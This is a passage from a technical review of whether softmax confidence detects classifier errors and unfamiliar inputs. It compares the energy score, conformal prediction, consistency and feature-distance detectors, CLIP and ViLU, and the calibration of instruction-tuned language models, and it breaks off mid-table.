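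Yet they also call it a common misconception that ordinary networks can't estimate predictive uncertainty. The class probabilities do estimate it, though possibly not very well. A Bayesian network should therefore have an equivalent ordinary network as its baseline, to justify the extra computation and complexity. The MSP is often lower for unfamiliar inputs, which Pearce and colleagues attribute to the geometry of the last layer and the filtering of features. It can therefore correlate with epistemic uncertainty without representing it.

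Existing comparisons have mixed results. Hayta and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Holm and colleagues that found softmax confidence competitive with Monte Carlo dropout for classifying text, and a large 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues that found it failed on some tasks when the data changed. De Jong and colleagues report that evidential networks gave better uncertainty estimates than ordinary ones for recognising hand grasps from muscle signals.

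A fair test should also measure separately how much an ensemble gains from averaging its members' predictions and how much it gains from using their spread. If one of two members gives class 1 a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.01, each has an MSP of 0.99, but their average has an MSP of 0.5, so a threshold on the average rejects the prediction without a second-order score. The spread is needed only to distinguish this case from one in which both members output 0.5, for example when deciding whether to label more photographs of the same kind.

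## Which other signals add information to the softmax output

Signals that might improve on a single softmax output include the spread of an ensemble's predictions and measures computed from the logits, the penultimate features, or the network's response to altered copies of the input. Many of these detect errors well on their own but may still add nothing to the maximum softmax probability (MSP) if they contain the same information.

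### How to test for added information

Suppose a network makes 200 predictions. Half have an MSP of 0.95, and 90 of these are correct. The other half have an MSP of 0.60, and 60 of these are correct. Two extra signals are available, each either high or low. Signal A is high for 90% of the predictions at 0.95 and 10% of those at 0.60, whether or not they are correct. Signal B is high for 60% of the correct predictions and 40% of the wrong ones at both levels of MSP. The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors, in percent.

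| Score | Alone | Among predictions with the same MSP | Combined with the MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Signal A | 66 | 50 | 70 |
| Signal B | 60 | 60 | 74.4 |

Signal A is the better detector on its own, but only because it correlates closely with the MSP. Among predictions with the same MSP, it does no better than chance, and combining it with the MSP does not improve detection. Signal B is weaker on its own, but combining it with the MSP improves detection by 4.4 points.

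A signal adds nothing to the logits if, among inputs with the same logits, the chance of a correct prediction doesn't depend on the signal. The logits are then sufficient for predicting correctness. For signals computed from altered inputs, Kalita and Singh prove that under this condition no combination of signal and logits has a higher AUROC than the best score computed from the logits alone.

The MSP of an imperfect network may fall short of that best score. For the earlier network that was overconfident about foxes, any signal that identifies foxes would improve on the MSP, even though the softmax vector already gives the predicted class. Improving on the MSP is therefore weaker evidence of new information than improving on the whole vector.

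Two inputs almost never have exactly the same softmax vector, so researchers use approximate tests. They group predictions with similar margins and measure the signal's AUROC within each group, or they fit a combined score on some labelled examples and test it on others. The separate test examples are necessary because fitting can make noise look helpful on the data it used.

### The overall level of the logits

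Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give the same probabilities as logits of 12, 11 and 10, so the softmax discards their overall level. Two common scores for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection keep it. The maximum-logit score is the largest logit, here 2 or 12. The energy score is the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, log Σ exp(zₖ), here 2.41 or 12.41. With this sign, high values indicate a familiar input. The two scores and the MSP are related by

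log MSP = maximum logit − energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), a different group from the one behind GEN, used this formula in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* to argue against the MSP. Familiar inputs tend to have both a high maximum logit and a high energy score, but the logarithm of the MSP is the first minus the second, so the two partly cancel. The energy score is the only information about the logits that the softmax removes. The logarithm of each probability is zₖ minus the energy score, so the probability vector and the energy score together are enough to recover every logit.

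They justify the score theoretically by treating the classifier as a model of how common each input is, with a density proportional to Σ exp(zₖ). They argue that training raises this quantity for the training examples. But this quantity is the sum S from the evidential version of softmax, and cross-entropy does not constrain S. The link to density is an interpretation of the network, and only experiments can show whether it holds.

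There is also reason to doubt that the level varies much. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits, which Bridle worked out, add up to zero over the classes. Multiplying each by the feature vector gives the gradient for that class's last-layer weights, so these gradients also add up to zero. Plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of the classes' weight vectors, and weight decay shrinks it. The average logit, which depends on that sum, then stays close to a constant for every input. (Optimisers that rescale the gradient of each weight separately can break this pattern.)

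If the average logit really is a constant c, then

energy score = c − average of log pₖ

For the photograph with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the average logit is 1 and the average log-probability is −1.41, so their difference is 2.41, as before. In such a network the energy score adds no information to the full softmax vector. It ranks inputs differently from the MSP because the average log-probability depends heavily on very small probabilities, as GEN does with a small γ.

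*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports observations that fit this account. The average logit was often similar for familiar and unfamiliar inputs, but familiar inputs had a higher maximum logit and lower logits for the classes that the network did not predict. The paper's score, LogitGap, is the average gap between the maximum logit and the others. Each gap equals a difference of log-probabilities, so LogitGap can also be computed from the softmax probabilities alone.

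### Energy and maximum logit in OOD tests

The maximum logit can help when a network has many similar classes. Suppose a network with 1,000 classes computes logits of 10 for two breeds of dog and 0 for everything else, given a photo of a dog. The MSP is only 0.49 because the two breeds share the probability. An unfamiliar object with a logit of 8 for one class and 0 for the rest has an MSP of 0.75. The MSP is higher for the unfamiliar object, while the maximum logit (10 against 8) and the energy score (10.7 against 8.3) are higher for the dog. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) reports that the maximum logit beat earlier methods in all its tests with high-resolution images and hundreds of classes.

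Liu, Owens and colleagues illustrated the energy score's advantage with a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number. The MSPs were 1.0 and 0.99, and the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. Both scores rank the two images in the same order, so the wider gap in energy is weak evidence of an advantage. Their full results for a network trained on CIFAR-10 are better evidence. The table includes the false-positive rate, the share of unfamiliar images that pass when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. All values are in percent.

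| Unfamiliar images | False positives, MSP | False positives, energy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 48.5 | 35.6 | 91.9 | 91.0 |
| Textures | 59.3 | 52.8 | 88.5 | 85.2 |
| Scenes, cropped | 30.8 | 8.3 | 95.7 | 98.4 |
| Average of six sets | 51.0 | 33.0 | 90.9 | 91.9 |

With the energy score, the average false-positive rate fell by 18 points, as the paper's abstract reports, but the average AUROC rose by only 1 point. On house-number images, the false-positive rate improved and the AUROC got worse, so the ROC curves must cross. For those images, the energy score would help an operator who wants to accept 95% of familiar images, but it might do worse than softmax at a much stricter threshold.

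The energy score showed no general advantage in more recent tests. Kalita and Singh compared it with the MSP on 14 publicly available CIFAR-10 networks. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the AUROC was 88.9 for energy and 89.0 for the MSP. With CIFAR-100 photographs, it was 85.3 for both. GEN, as described earlier, beat the energy score using only the probabilities. For a new network, it makes sense to calculate all three scores, since this adds almost no computation, and choose between them on unfamiliar examples similar to those expected in use.

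### Energy scores in prediction sets

Conformal prediction offers a way to test whether the energy score improves on softmax probabilities that are already in use. A conformal classifier outputs a set of classes that contains the true class with a chosen probability, such as 95%, as long as new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data. For each labelled calibration example, the engineer computes how badly the true label fits the input, then finds the threshold that 95% of these values fall below. The set for a new input contains every class whose value is below the threshold.

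A common measure of fit, APS, adds up the probabilities from the most probable class down to the class in question. For the photograph with probabilities of 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for fox, the sums are 0.665, 0.910 and 1. A threshold of 0.95 gives the set {cat, dog}.

Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*, multiply each value by a factor that almost equals the energy score when that score is large and positive. This is equivalent to dividing each input's threshold by its factor, so a high energy score lowers the threshold and shrinks the prediction set. The coverage guarantee still holds because the engineer computes the threshold from calibration values scaled in the same way.

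The next table gives the average number of classes in a set, as reported in a preprint by the method's inventors. Coverage was almost the same with and without the factor.

| Dataset | Guarantee | APS | APS with energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 3.17 | 3.16 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 25.79 | 22.90 |
| ImageNet | 90% | 1.60 | 1.66 |
| ImageNet | 99% | 39.08 | 32.93 |
| Places365 | 90% | 7.56 | 7.11 |
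| Places365 | 99% | 46.81 | 40.73 |

The factor made the sets 11% to 16% smaller at the strictest guarantee. At the 90% guarantee, it made little difference on CIFAR-100 and slightly enlarged the sets on ImageNet. It helped more on a version of CIFAR-100 with few training images for some classes, where it reduced the average set size at 95% from 17.2 to 13.3 classes.

On unfamiliar photographs of places, the network trained on CIFAR-100 produced sets of 6.2 classes with plain APS and 86.8 with the energy factor, out of 100. The jump is so large because an APS value can't exceed 1, so once the divided threshold passes 1, the set contains every class. If the threshold before division were 20, an energy score of 32.5 would lower it to 0.62, but a score of 14.1 would lower it only to 1.42. With RAPS and SAPS, two refinements of APS that give smaller sets, the sets at 90% grew only from 3.7 to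 5.5 classes and from 3.8 to 5.6, respectively.

The experiments show that the energy score improves on how these methods use the softmax output, but they don't establish the stronger claim that softmax probabilities lack the necessary information. If the average logit is nearly constant, a factor computed from the average log-probability would shrink the sets just as well. Akhavan Attar and colleagues also prove that the energy score follows the density "implied by the model", but this is true by definition of that density and doesn't show how common the inputs really are.

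### An earlier comparison of failure detectors

Detectors that are good at spotting unfamiliar inputs are often poor at catching classification errors. This is the central point of *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, ICLR 2023). Four research communities, working on misclassification, out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, selective classification and uncertainty, all claimed to want to catch a classifier's failures, but each used its own tests and rarely compared its methods with the others'.

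The paper's example is a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears. A photograph of an ape species absent from the training data counts as unfamiliar, but the classifier may well label it correctly. An OOD test rewards a score for rejecting that photograph and for accepting a familiar one that the classifier gets wrong. Error tests have a different flaw, because a method that changes the network's training also changes which predictions are wrong, and therefore which errors it is tested on. If the method adds errors that are easy to detect, its AUROC rises while its accuracy falls.

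Jaeger and colleagues therefore used the AURC to test how well scores from all four communities caught the classifier's actual failures. The tests covered tissue images, wildlife cameras and standard photograph sets, with changes ranging from image corruption to new classes. The MSP did best overall against scores that included entropy, Monte Carlo dropout with 50 runs, and the outputs of networks trained to estimate their own confidence. Some of the same researchers later criticised the AURC for giving a few confident errors too much weight, so the ranking may depend on the measure. The networks are also several generations old, so the 2026 tests are more relevant to anyone choosing a score today.

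### Altered copies of the input

In a preprint of October 2026, Kalita and Singh tested whether a prediction's sensitivity to mild image changes reveals errors that the softmax output misses. They applied six changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, 10% more brightness, 10% more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. Label stability is the share of altered copies for which the predicted class stays the same, and confidence deviation is the average change in the MSP. Their consistency score averages label stability and one minus the confidence deviation.

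Their main comparison used four convolutional networks with weights frozen after training on ImageNet. They trained only a new last layer for each of four datasets and ran each combination three times. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for detecting errors on clean images.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 photographs | Scenes | Retinal scans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.3 | 95.0 | 89.2 | 77.8 | 87.6 |
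| Logit margin | 88.3 | 95.0 | 89.1 | 77.3 | 87.4 |
| Entropy | 87.3 | 94.0 | 88.4 | 78.2 | 87.0 |
| Consistency score | 80.2 | 91.8 | 86.1 | 69.3 | 81.9 |
| Maximum logit | 81.3 | 91.0 | 72.2 | 77.3 | 80.4 |
| Energy | 79.4 | 89.0 | 68.6 | 76.7 | 78.4 |
| Label stability | 73.7 | 76.6 | 68.3 | 61.6 | 70.0 |

The consistency score averaged 5.7 points below the MSP (95% interval 4.3 to 7.3) and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Its average was also lower than the MSP's for transformers (85.5 against 89.1) and for networks trained entirely on CIFAR-10 (90.4 against 92.0). This result is more credible than most self-evaluations because researchers have little incentive to report that their own method performs worse than one that needs no extra computation.

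The energy score ranks low partly because of its formula. It equals the maximum logit minus log MSP, so at the same maximum logit, a less certain prediction gets a higher score. With a maximum logit of 10, the energy score is 10.01 at an MSP of 0.99 and 10.92 at an MSP of 0.40. This is the wrong direction for error detection, which would explain why energy did worse than the maximum logit on all four datasets. Kalita and Singh add that they trained the last layer only briefly, which left the scale of the logits uncalibrated. But Shin and Kim found the same ranking on fully trained ImageNet networks. For the transformer ViT-B/16, the AUROC was 85.4 with the MSP, 80.2 with the maximum logit and 77.4 with energy.

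### Why consistency repeats the margin

To change the predicted class, an alteration must lower the top logit and raise a rival by enough, in total, to close the gap between them. From this, Kalita and Singh derive a simple inequality. If an alteration changes the prediction, then

logit margin ≤ √2 × displacement

where the displacement is the length of the vector of changes in the logits. Suppose the margin is 5, and an alteration lowers the top logit by 2 and raises the runner-up by 2. The displacement is √8, or 2.83, and √2 times this is 4. Since 4 is less than 5, the prediction can't change.

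Whether a prediction stays the same therefore depends on its margin and its displacement. The softmax output already gives the margin, as log p₁ − log p₂, so consistency can add information only if wrong predictions have larger displacements than correct ones with similar logits.

Kalita and Singh tested this by sorting the predictions in each of 84 runs into ten groups by margin and, within each group, treating a small displacement as a sign of a correct prediction. The average AUROC was 51.5, barely above chance, and it exceeded 50 in only 37 of the 84 runs. Label stability was slightly better, at 53.5. Adding both signals to a model that already used the margin raised its AUROC on held-out data by 0.3 points. The alterations move the logits of right and wrong predictions by similar amounts, and the predictions that flip mostly have small margins.

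The inequality also lets an engineer use the margin to certify new images. The engineer measures displacements on unlabelled calibration images, chooses a high quantile, and certifies any new image whose margin exceeds it. If the new images come from the same distribution as the calibration images, the chance that an image is certified but still changes class under the six alterations is at most a chosen level. At a level of 5%, the rule certified 23% of images. The network's predictions were correct for 98.9% of those images and 82.6% of the others. Certifying a new image takes only one run of the network.

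One score from altered images did beat the MSP on clean data. It averages the network's confidence over mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each image, rather than measuring disagreement. On the networks trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 93.9, against 92.0 for the MSP. Kalita and Singh suggest that averaging gives a better estimate of the posterior. On a separate group of 13 networks with retrained last layers, however, both scores had an AUROC of 86.5. The gain on CIFAR-10 is worth having if there is enough compute for a few extra runs per image, but it needs to be checked on each network.

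### Noise, attacks and changed class frequencies

Consistency added information when the network's confidence was inflated. On CIFAR-10 images with strong noise, average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points, and the consistency score beat the logit margin by 5 to 11 points of AUROC. Checking consistency under blurring alone gave an AUROC of 87.8, compared with 75.3 for the margin. Blurring removes part of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. But on blurred images the consistency score was about 4 points worse than the margin, and over all 19 kinds of corruption it was slightly worse than the MSP.

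An operator therefore has to know which problem is present. A model that combined consistency with confidence gained 13 points under noise when the researchers fitted it to labelled examples of the same noise. The gain was 6.7 points when the fitting data included other kinds of noise, 0.9 when they fitted it to clean images, and 0.2 when they fitted it to every corruption except noise. A new deployment usually lacks labelled examples of a similar problem.

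An adversarial attack changes each pixel by a tiny amount, chosen to make the network confident in a wrong class. Kalita and Singh wrote down their predictions before testing the scores on such attacks. With changes of at most 2/255 of the pixel range, the consistency score distinguished attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 82.9. The MSP's AUROC was 37.0, worse than chance, because confidence was higher on the attacked images than on the clean ones. At 8/255, the consistency score's AUROC was 72.6 and the MSP's was 2.3. The shift in the penultimate features under the six alterations detected attacks better than either score, with AUROCs between 88.8 and 93.6.

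These attackers did not know about the detector. When Kalita and Singh designed an attack that also tried to keep the prediction stable, the AUROC of the consistency score fell as low as 5. But that attack changed the predicted class in only 9% of cases, compared with 100% for the ordinary attack of the same size. At least under this design, it was hard to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. They did not try stronger attacks and do not claim that the detector offers general protection.

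The retinal scans show a kind of error that neither confidence nor stability detects well. In the training data, 47% of scans were normal and only 8% showed drusen, small deposits under the retina, but the test set contained equal numbers of each class. One network found 12% of the drusen cases, and its wrong answers were as stable as its other predictions. Using the test set's class frequencies to correct the logits, as with the skin photographs, raised the average share of drusen cases found from 14% to 53%.

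### What distances between features add

A network's penultimate-layer features are the most popular source of extra information, and the abnormality module of 2016 had already used a network's internal activations to find unfamiliar inputs. These features have worked poorly for detecting errors. Gogulapati found that adding a feature distance to the softmax scores made error detection worse. In another preprint of October 2026, Shin and Kim investigated why such distances fail and built a detector called CANARY from the part that still works.

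Shin and Kim start from what they call a blind spot in the MSP, which is a single number computed from many features (768 in ViT-B/16). At any given input, the MSP rises fastest in one direction of feature space, and a small step in any of the 767 independent directions perpendicular to it leaves the MSP almost unchanged. This is true only for small steps, because the direction of fastest increase differs from input to input. It is also true of any smooth score that reduces the features to one number, including a distance. Shin and Kim therefore treat variation in the directions that the MSP ignores as necessary for a useful signal, but not sufficient.

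Despite the blind spot, the full probability vector may still contain the missing information. ViT-B/16 computes 1,000 ImageNet logits from 768 features. If the differences between the classes' weight vectors span all 768 dimensions, solving a set of linear equations recovers the features exactly from the log-probabilities. Two images with the same probability vector would then have the same features, and no score based on these features could separate them. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features for the same 1,000 classes, so its probability vector must lose some information about the features. For a network like ViT-B/16, a feature distance may simply be a convenient way to use information in the probability vector that the MSP discards.

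Shin and Kim varied three choices in a distance score: which directions of feature space to use, how to measure distance, and which training examples to compare with. Comparing an image only with training examples of its predicted class, instead of all training examples, had by far the largest effect. It raised the AUROC on ViT-B/16 by 5.6 points when the distance was used alone. When they combined each distance with the MSP, the advantage shrank to about 0.2 points on every network tested.

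Their explanation is that cross-entropy training arranges the features so that the classes separate along the directions the last layer uses. An ordinary distance mostly measures how well an image fits its predicted class along those directions, and a poor fit there also lowers the MSP, so the distance behaves like signal A in the earlier example. The remaining 0.2 points are an average, and the choice mattered more on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are difficult for classifiers. Comparing with the predicted class still helped on every network there, but comparing with all classes made the combined score worse on ViT-B/16.

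### How CANARY works

CANARY requires no further training of the network. It computes its score in four steps:

1. Find the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and remove them. The rest is the residual, which has 256 dimensions for ViT-B/16.
2. Measure the distance from the new image's residual to its 100th nearest neighbour among training images of the predicted class.
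3. Convert the distance and the MSP to percentiles among correctly classified validation images, so that a low value means unusual for a correct prediction.
4. Add the logarithms of the two percentiles, with a weight w on the MSP and 1 − w on the distance.

One photograph has an MSP at the 50th percentile, but its residual is farther from its class than that of 99% of correctly classified images. If w is 0.8, its score is 0.8 log 0.50 + 0.2 log 0.01, or −1.48. Another photograph has an MSP at the 30th percentile but a fairly typical residual, at 0.60. It scores −1.07, so it ranks as more trustworthy.

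Shin and Kim chose w using clean, labelled validation images and then kept it fixed. They tested five ImageNet networks under 77 conditions each: 15 synthetic corruptions at five strengths, ImageNet-A, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting errors, in percent.

| Network | MSP | CANARY | Gain in points | Weight on the MSP |
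|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 85.37 | 85.45 | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| ResNet-50 | 83.89 | 84.01 | 0.12 | 0.95 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.31 | 85.76 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Swin-B | 82.98 | 83.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.18 | 84.06 | 0.88 | 0.70 |

The preprint emphasises that CANARY matched or improved on the MSP in 382 of the 385 conditions, measured by the AURC minus its best possible value at the same accuracy. By AUROC the count was 379, and the largest loss was 0.02 points. CANARY is reliable, but these counts exaggerate its benefit because almost all the conditions are corrupted versions of the same images and so are far from independent. A score that gives the MSP a weight of 0.95 also can't easily do much worse than the MSP. On EfficientNet-B4, the AUROC gain of 0.88 points means that, among pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, CANARY correctly orders about nine more in every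 thousand, compared with less than one more on ViT-B/16.

The gains were larger on realistic changes. On ImageNet-R they ranged from 0.17 points for ViT-B/16 to 2.80 for EfficientNet-B4, the largest in the main tests. On ObjectNet, a separate collection of everyday objects that Shin and Kim held back as a further test, they ranged from zero to 1.74 points. Networks whose MSP ranked clean images less well tended to gain more. Two versions of ViT-B/16 with different fine-tuning also followed this pattern, as the one with the weaker MSP gained 0.42 points and the other gained 0.08. An engineer could therefore use clean validation data to estimate the likely benefit before building the detector.

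Other results in the preprint raise doubts about this explanation. If the useful signal lay only in the residual, the number of directions removed should matter. But on Swin-B, removing none instead of 512 changed the combined AUROC by less than 0.1 points, while CANARY's total gain was 0.79. Shin and Kim reply that combining the distance with the MSP already cancels the redundant part. That is plausible, but it also means that a plain distance to the predicted class does nearly as well when properly combined with the MSP.

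CANARY's advantage over rival scores also depends on the data. On two networks trained on CIFAR-100, a score based on distance to the decision boundary beat CANARY, 80.1 to 79.6 and 80.0 to 78.8. In the ImageNet tests, that score was as much as 6.6 points below the MSP, so CANARY is the safer choice for someone who can't test both. CANARY adds about 50 microseconds per image on a consumer graphics card and requires storing 0.6 gigabytes of training residuals for ViT-B/16.

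CANARY can't detect an unfamiliar image whose features are typical of the wrong class. For example, the handwritten digits with features like those of ankle boots would have a small distance to the boots and a high MSP. Shin and Kim suggest adding a signal computed from the raw input for such cases but have not yet tested one.

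## Softmax confidence in zero-shot and language-model classifiers

The classifiers discussed so far learned a fixed list of classes from labelled examples. Many newer systems instead receive the possible answers along with the input. The wording and number of these answers affect the maximum softmax probability (MSP), even if the image or question stays the same.

### Classifying images with labels the user writes

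CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. Training on images and their captions made the two lists similar when the text describes the image. To classify a photograph of furniture, a user writes one caption per label, such as "a photo of a sofa". CLIP measures the similarity between the image and each caption by the cosine of the angle between their lists. If sₖ is the similarity for label k, its probability is

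pₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

The similarities divided by τ act as logits. The temperature τ comes from training, which matched images with captions, so it may not suit the user's labels. This method is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the classes.

At a temperature of 0.01, similarities of 0.25 for "sofa" and 0.22 for "armchair" become logits of 25 and 22. The MSP is 0.95, the same as for logits of 5 and 2. The next table starts from logits of 5 and 2 and changes only the list of labels.

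| Labels offered, with logits | Top label | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| sofa 5, armchair 2 | sofa | 0.95 |
| sofa 5, armchair 2, couch 5 | sofa or couch | 0.49 |
| sofa 5, armchair 2, and 1,000 others at 0 | sofa | 0.13 |
| armchair 2, lamp 0 | armchair | 0.88 |

Adding the synonym "couch" lowers the MSP from 0.95 to 0.49, although the image is unchanged. The odds of "sofa" against "armchair" stay at 20 to 1 in every row that has both labels, because they depend only on those two logits. In the last row, the correct label is missing and a wrong one gets a probability of 0.88.

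A probability of 0.49 is reasonable if the question is which word an annotator wrote down, since "sofa" and "couch" may be equally likely. But a user who wants to know whether the picture shows a sofa should treat the two as one label. Adding their probabilities gives 0.98, slightly more than the original 0.95, because the softmax counts the object twice. Averaging their exponentials before the division restores 0.95.

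Synonyms can also reverse the ranking of images by confidence. Suppose a second photograph has logits of 4 for "armchair" and 2 for "sofa". Its MSP is 0.88, so it ranks as less certain than the first photograph. Adding "couch" with a logit of 2 lowers the second photograph's MSP only to 0.79, so it now ranks well above the first. Temperature scaling can't restore the original order, because two labels tied for first place can't each have a probability above 0.5.

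### How well CLIP's confidence finds its errors

In *ViLU*, Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025) tested whether this MSP detects CLIP's mistakes. They ran a standard version of CLIP on 13 image datasets, including ImageNet, flowers, aircraft, textures and satellite images, using each dataset's class names as the labels. CLIP was right on 62.7% of images on average. The table gives the average AUROC and the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, both in percent. A lower false-positive rate is better.

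| Score | AUROC | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 81.8 | 70.6 |
| MSP after temperature scaling | 82.0 | 69.5 |
| Entropy | 80.2 | 74.0 |
| DOCTOR | 81.6 | 71.2 |
| Rel-U | 80.7 | 68.6 |

DOCTOR, which ranks inputs by the sum of squared probabilities, performed almost the same as the MSP, as it did for ordinary image classifiers. Rel-U also uses labelled examples to learn which pairs of classes indicate an error when they appear together. Lafon and colleagues write that the MSP outperformed both, but Rel-U had a lower false-positive rate than the MSP. Rel-U's AUROC was higher than the MSP's on satellite images (76.3 against 64.1) but lower on ImageNet (75.1 against 80.8). This may be because a table of class pairs for ImageNet has a million entries, which are hard to estimate.

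The MSP tended to do worse on datasets where CLIP was less accurate. On the satellite images, its AUROC was 64.1 and CLIP's accuracy was 35.8%. But accuracy isn't the only influence, since the AUROC was 75.7 on the aircraft images, where CLIP was only about half as accurate.

### What a learned predictor adds

ViLU is a small network trained to predict whether CLIP's answer is wrong. It takes three vectors as input: one for the image, one for the predicted label, and a weighted average of the vectors for all the candidate labels. The weights depend on the image, so labels that plausibly fit it can count for more. ViLU learns from images on which CLIP's answer is known to be right or wrong.

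ViLU lowered the average false-positive rate by 40.7 points, from 70.6% to about 30%. Compared with the MSP, it raised AUROC from 89.9 to 98.3 on CIFAR-10, from 86.6 to 98.7 on flowers, and from 80.8 to 89.5 on ImageNet. These gains were far larger than those from any formula for combining the probabilities.

In an ablation, the researchers removed parts of the network to find where the gain came from. With only the image, the AUROC on ImageNet was 78.7, below the MSP. Adding the predicted label raised it to 88.8, and adding the other candidates raised it to 89.5. On CC12M, a collection of captioned web images, CLIP had to pick each image's caption from those of a batch of 1,024 images. The other candidates mattered more there because they changed from one batch to the next. The AUROC was 88.9 without them and 95.2 with them, compared with 88.8 for the MSP.

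Larger batches also made errors harder to detect. As the number of captions rose from 128 to 32,768, AUROC fell from 92.7 to 83.7 for the MSP and from 96.9 to 91.1 for ViLU. The decline may be partly due to new mistakes that CLIP can make when it has more captions to choose from.

ViLU had an advantage over the MSP in this comparison because it was trained on labelled images from each dataset, while the MSP needs none. On ImageNet, ViLU beat the MSP with only 2.5% of the training data, so the amount of labelling can be modest. However, an engineer could also use the labelled images to improve the classifier, and the experiment doesn't compare the two uses.

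Most of ViLU's advantage over the MSP disappeared when it was trained without labels from the target dataset. Lafon and colleagues trained ViLU on CC12M, with the MSP as an extra input, and tested it on 12 other datasets. Its average false-positive rate was 68.6%, compared with 70.5% for the MSP. In their table, ViLU did worse than the MSP on four of the 12, including photographs of cars (84.1% against 73.4%), although they state that it did better on all of them. The MSP is therefore still a reasonable choice when no labelled images are available for a new set of labels.

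### How a language model's answer becomes a probability

A language model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, where a token is a word or part of a word. A softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. In a multiple-choice test, the prompt labels each answer with a letter, and the probability of the chosen letter is the confidence score.

Researchers compute a language model's softmax confidence in a multiple-choice answer in two ways. Suppose the letters A to D have probabilities of 0.36, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04, and other tokens, such as "The", share the remaining 0.40. *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) applies the softmax to the whole vocabulary, which gives A a confidence of 0.36. *UQMIA* (2026), a study of questions on medical imaging, applies it to the four letters only, which gives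 0.60.

The difference matters most for base models, which have learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning then trains them to follow requests. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) measured the total probability assigned to the four letters. With the prompt they chose, it averaged 24% for base models and 99% for instruction-tuned ones.

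Adding a label in CLIP leaves the other labels' logits unchanged. A language model, however, receives all the options in its prompt, so adding one can change every logit and therefore the odds between two existing options.

Other parts of the prompt also affect confidence. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked instruction-tuned models whether a given answer was correct and recorded the probability of "true". This probability was on average 16 percentage points higher when the prompt presented the answer as the model's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) found that, for short written answers, changing the text before an answer even changed how well the answer's probability separated correct answers from errors.

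### What instruction tuning does to the level

Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Plaut and colleagues point out that this result applies to base models, and that the one tuned model in that study was quite miscalibrated.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six models before and after tuning on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. The table gives accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), in percent, for each base model and for its tuned version in the usual chat format.

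| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, base | ECE, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 10.3 | 24.5 |

Every model became more accurate and worse calibrated. The ECE rose by 15.8 points on average. The tuning accounted for 13.1 of those points and the chat format for the rest.

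According to the paper, these errors cover the probabilities of all four options, but the figures seem to describe only the chosen answer. The tuned Gemma 3 4B has a Brier score of 0.416. If the score were averaged over four options, a wrong prediction could add at most 0.5 and a right one at most 0.25, so at 58.1% accuracy the score could not exceed 0.36. The reported score is almost equal to the model's error rate of 0.419, as expected if it covers only the chosen answer and the model gives nearly every chosen answer a probability close to 1.

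Müller and colleagues observed the same concentration in many of the tuned models they tested, though not in Mistral's. They argue that such scores are no longer useful for judging individual answers. They are right about a threshold such as 0.9, which would accept almost everything, but probabilities very close to 1 can still rank inputs, as they did for the digit classifier given random noise.

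### Whether the probabilities still rank errors

Plaut and colleagues tested the ranking on 14 chat models, using five datasets and two wordings of the prompt. Most models were clearly overconfident, yet the AUROC of the MSP was 85.5 for GPT-4 Turbo and 81.7 for Llama 3 70B. It was only 51.8 for Falcon 7B, which answered 29.1% of the questions correctly. Across models, AUROC rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83), while calibration error was not significantly related to accuracy. However, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo had different AUROCs (61.6 and 75.7) despite similar accuracy (69.0% and 67.3%).

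They also let the models abstain, with one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty of one or two points for a wrong answer. Twenty labelled questions were enough to choose a threshold that substantially improved the scores.

More recent results on medical images are weaker. Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, gave 12 vision-language models 1,680 questions about scans and other images, each with two to five options. Some of the results for the probability of the chosen letter, in percent:

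| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0 | 72.0 | 20.5 |
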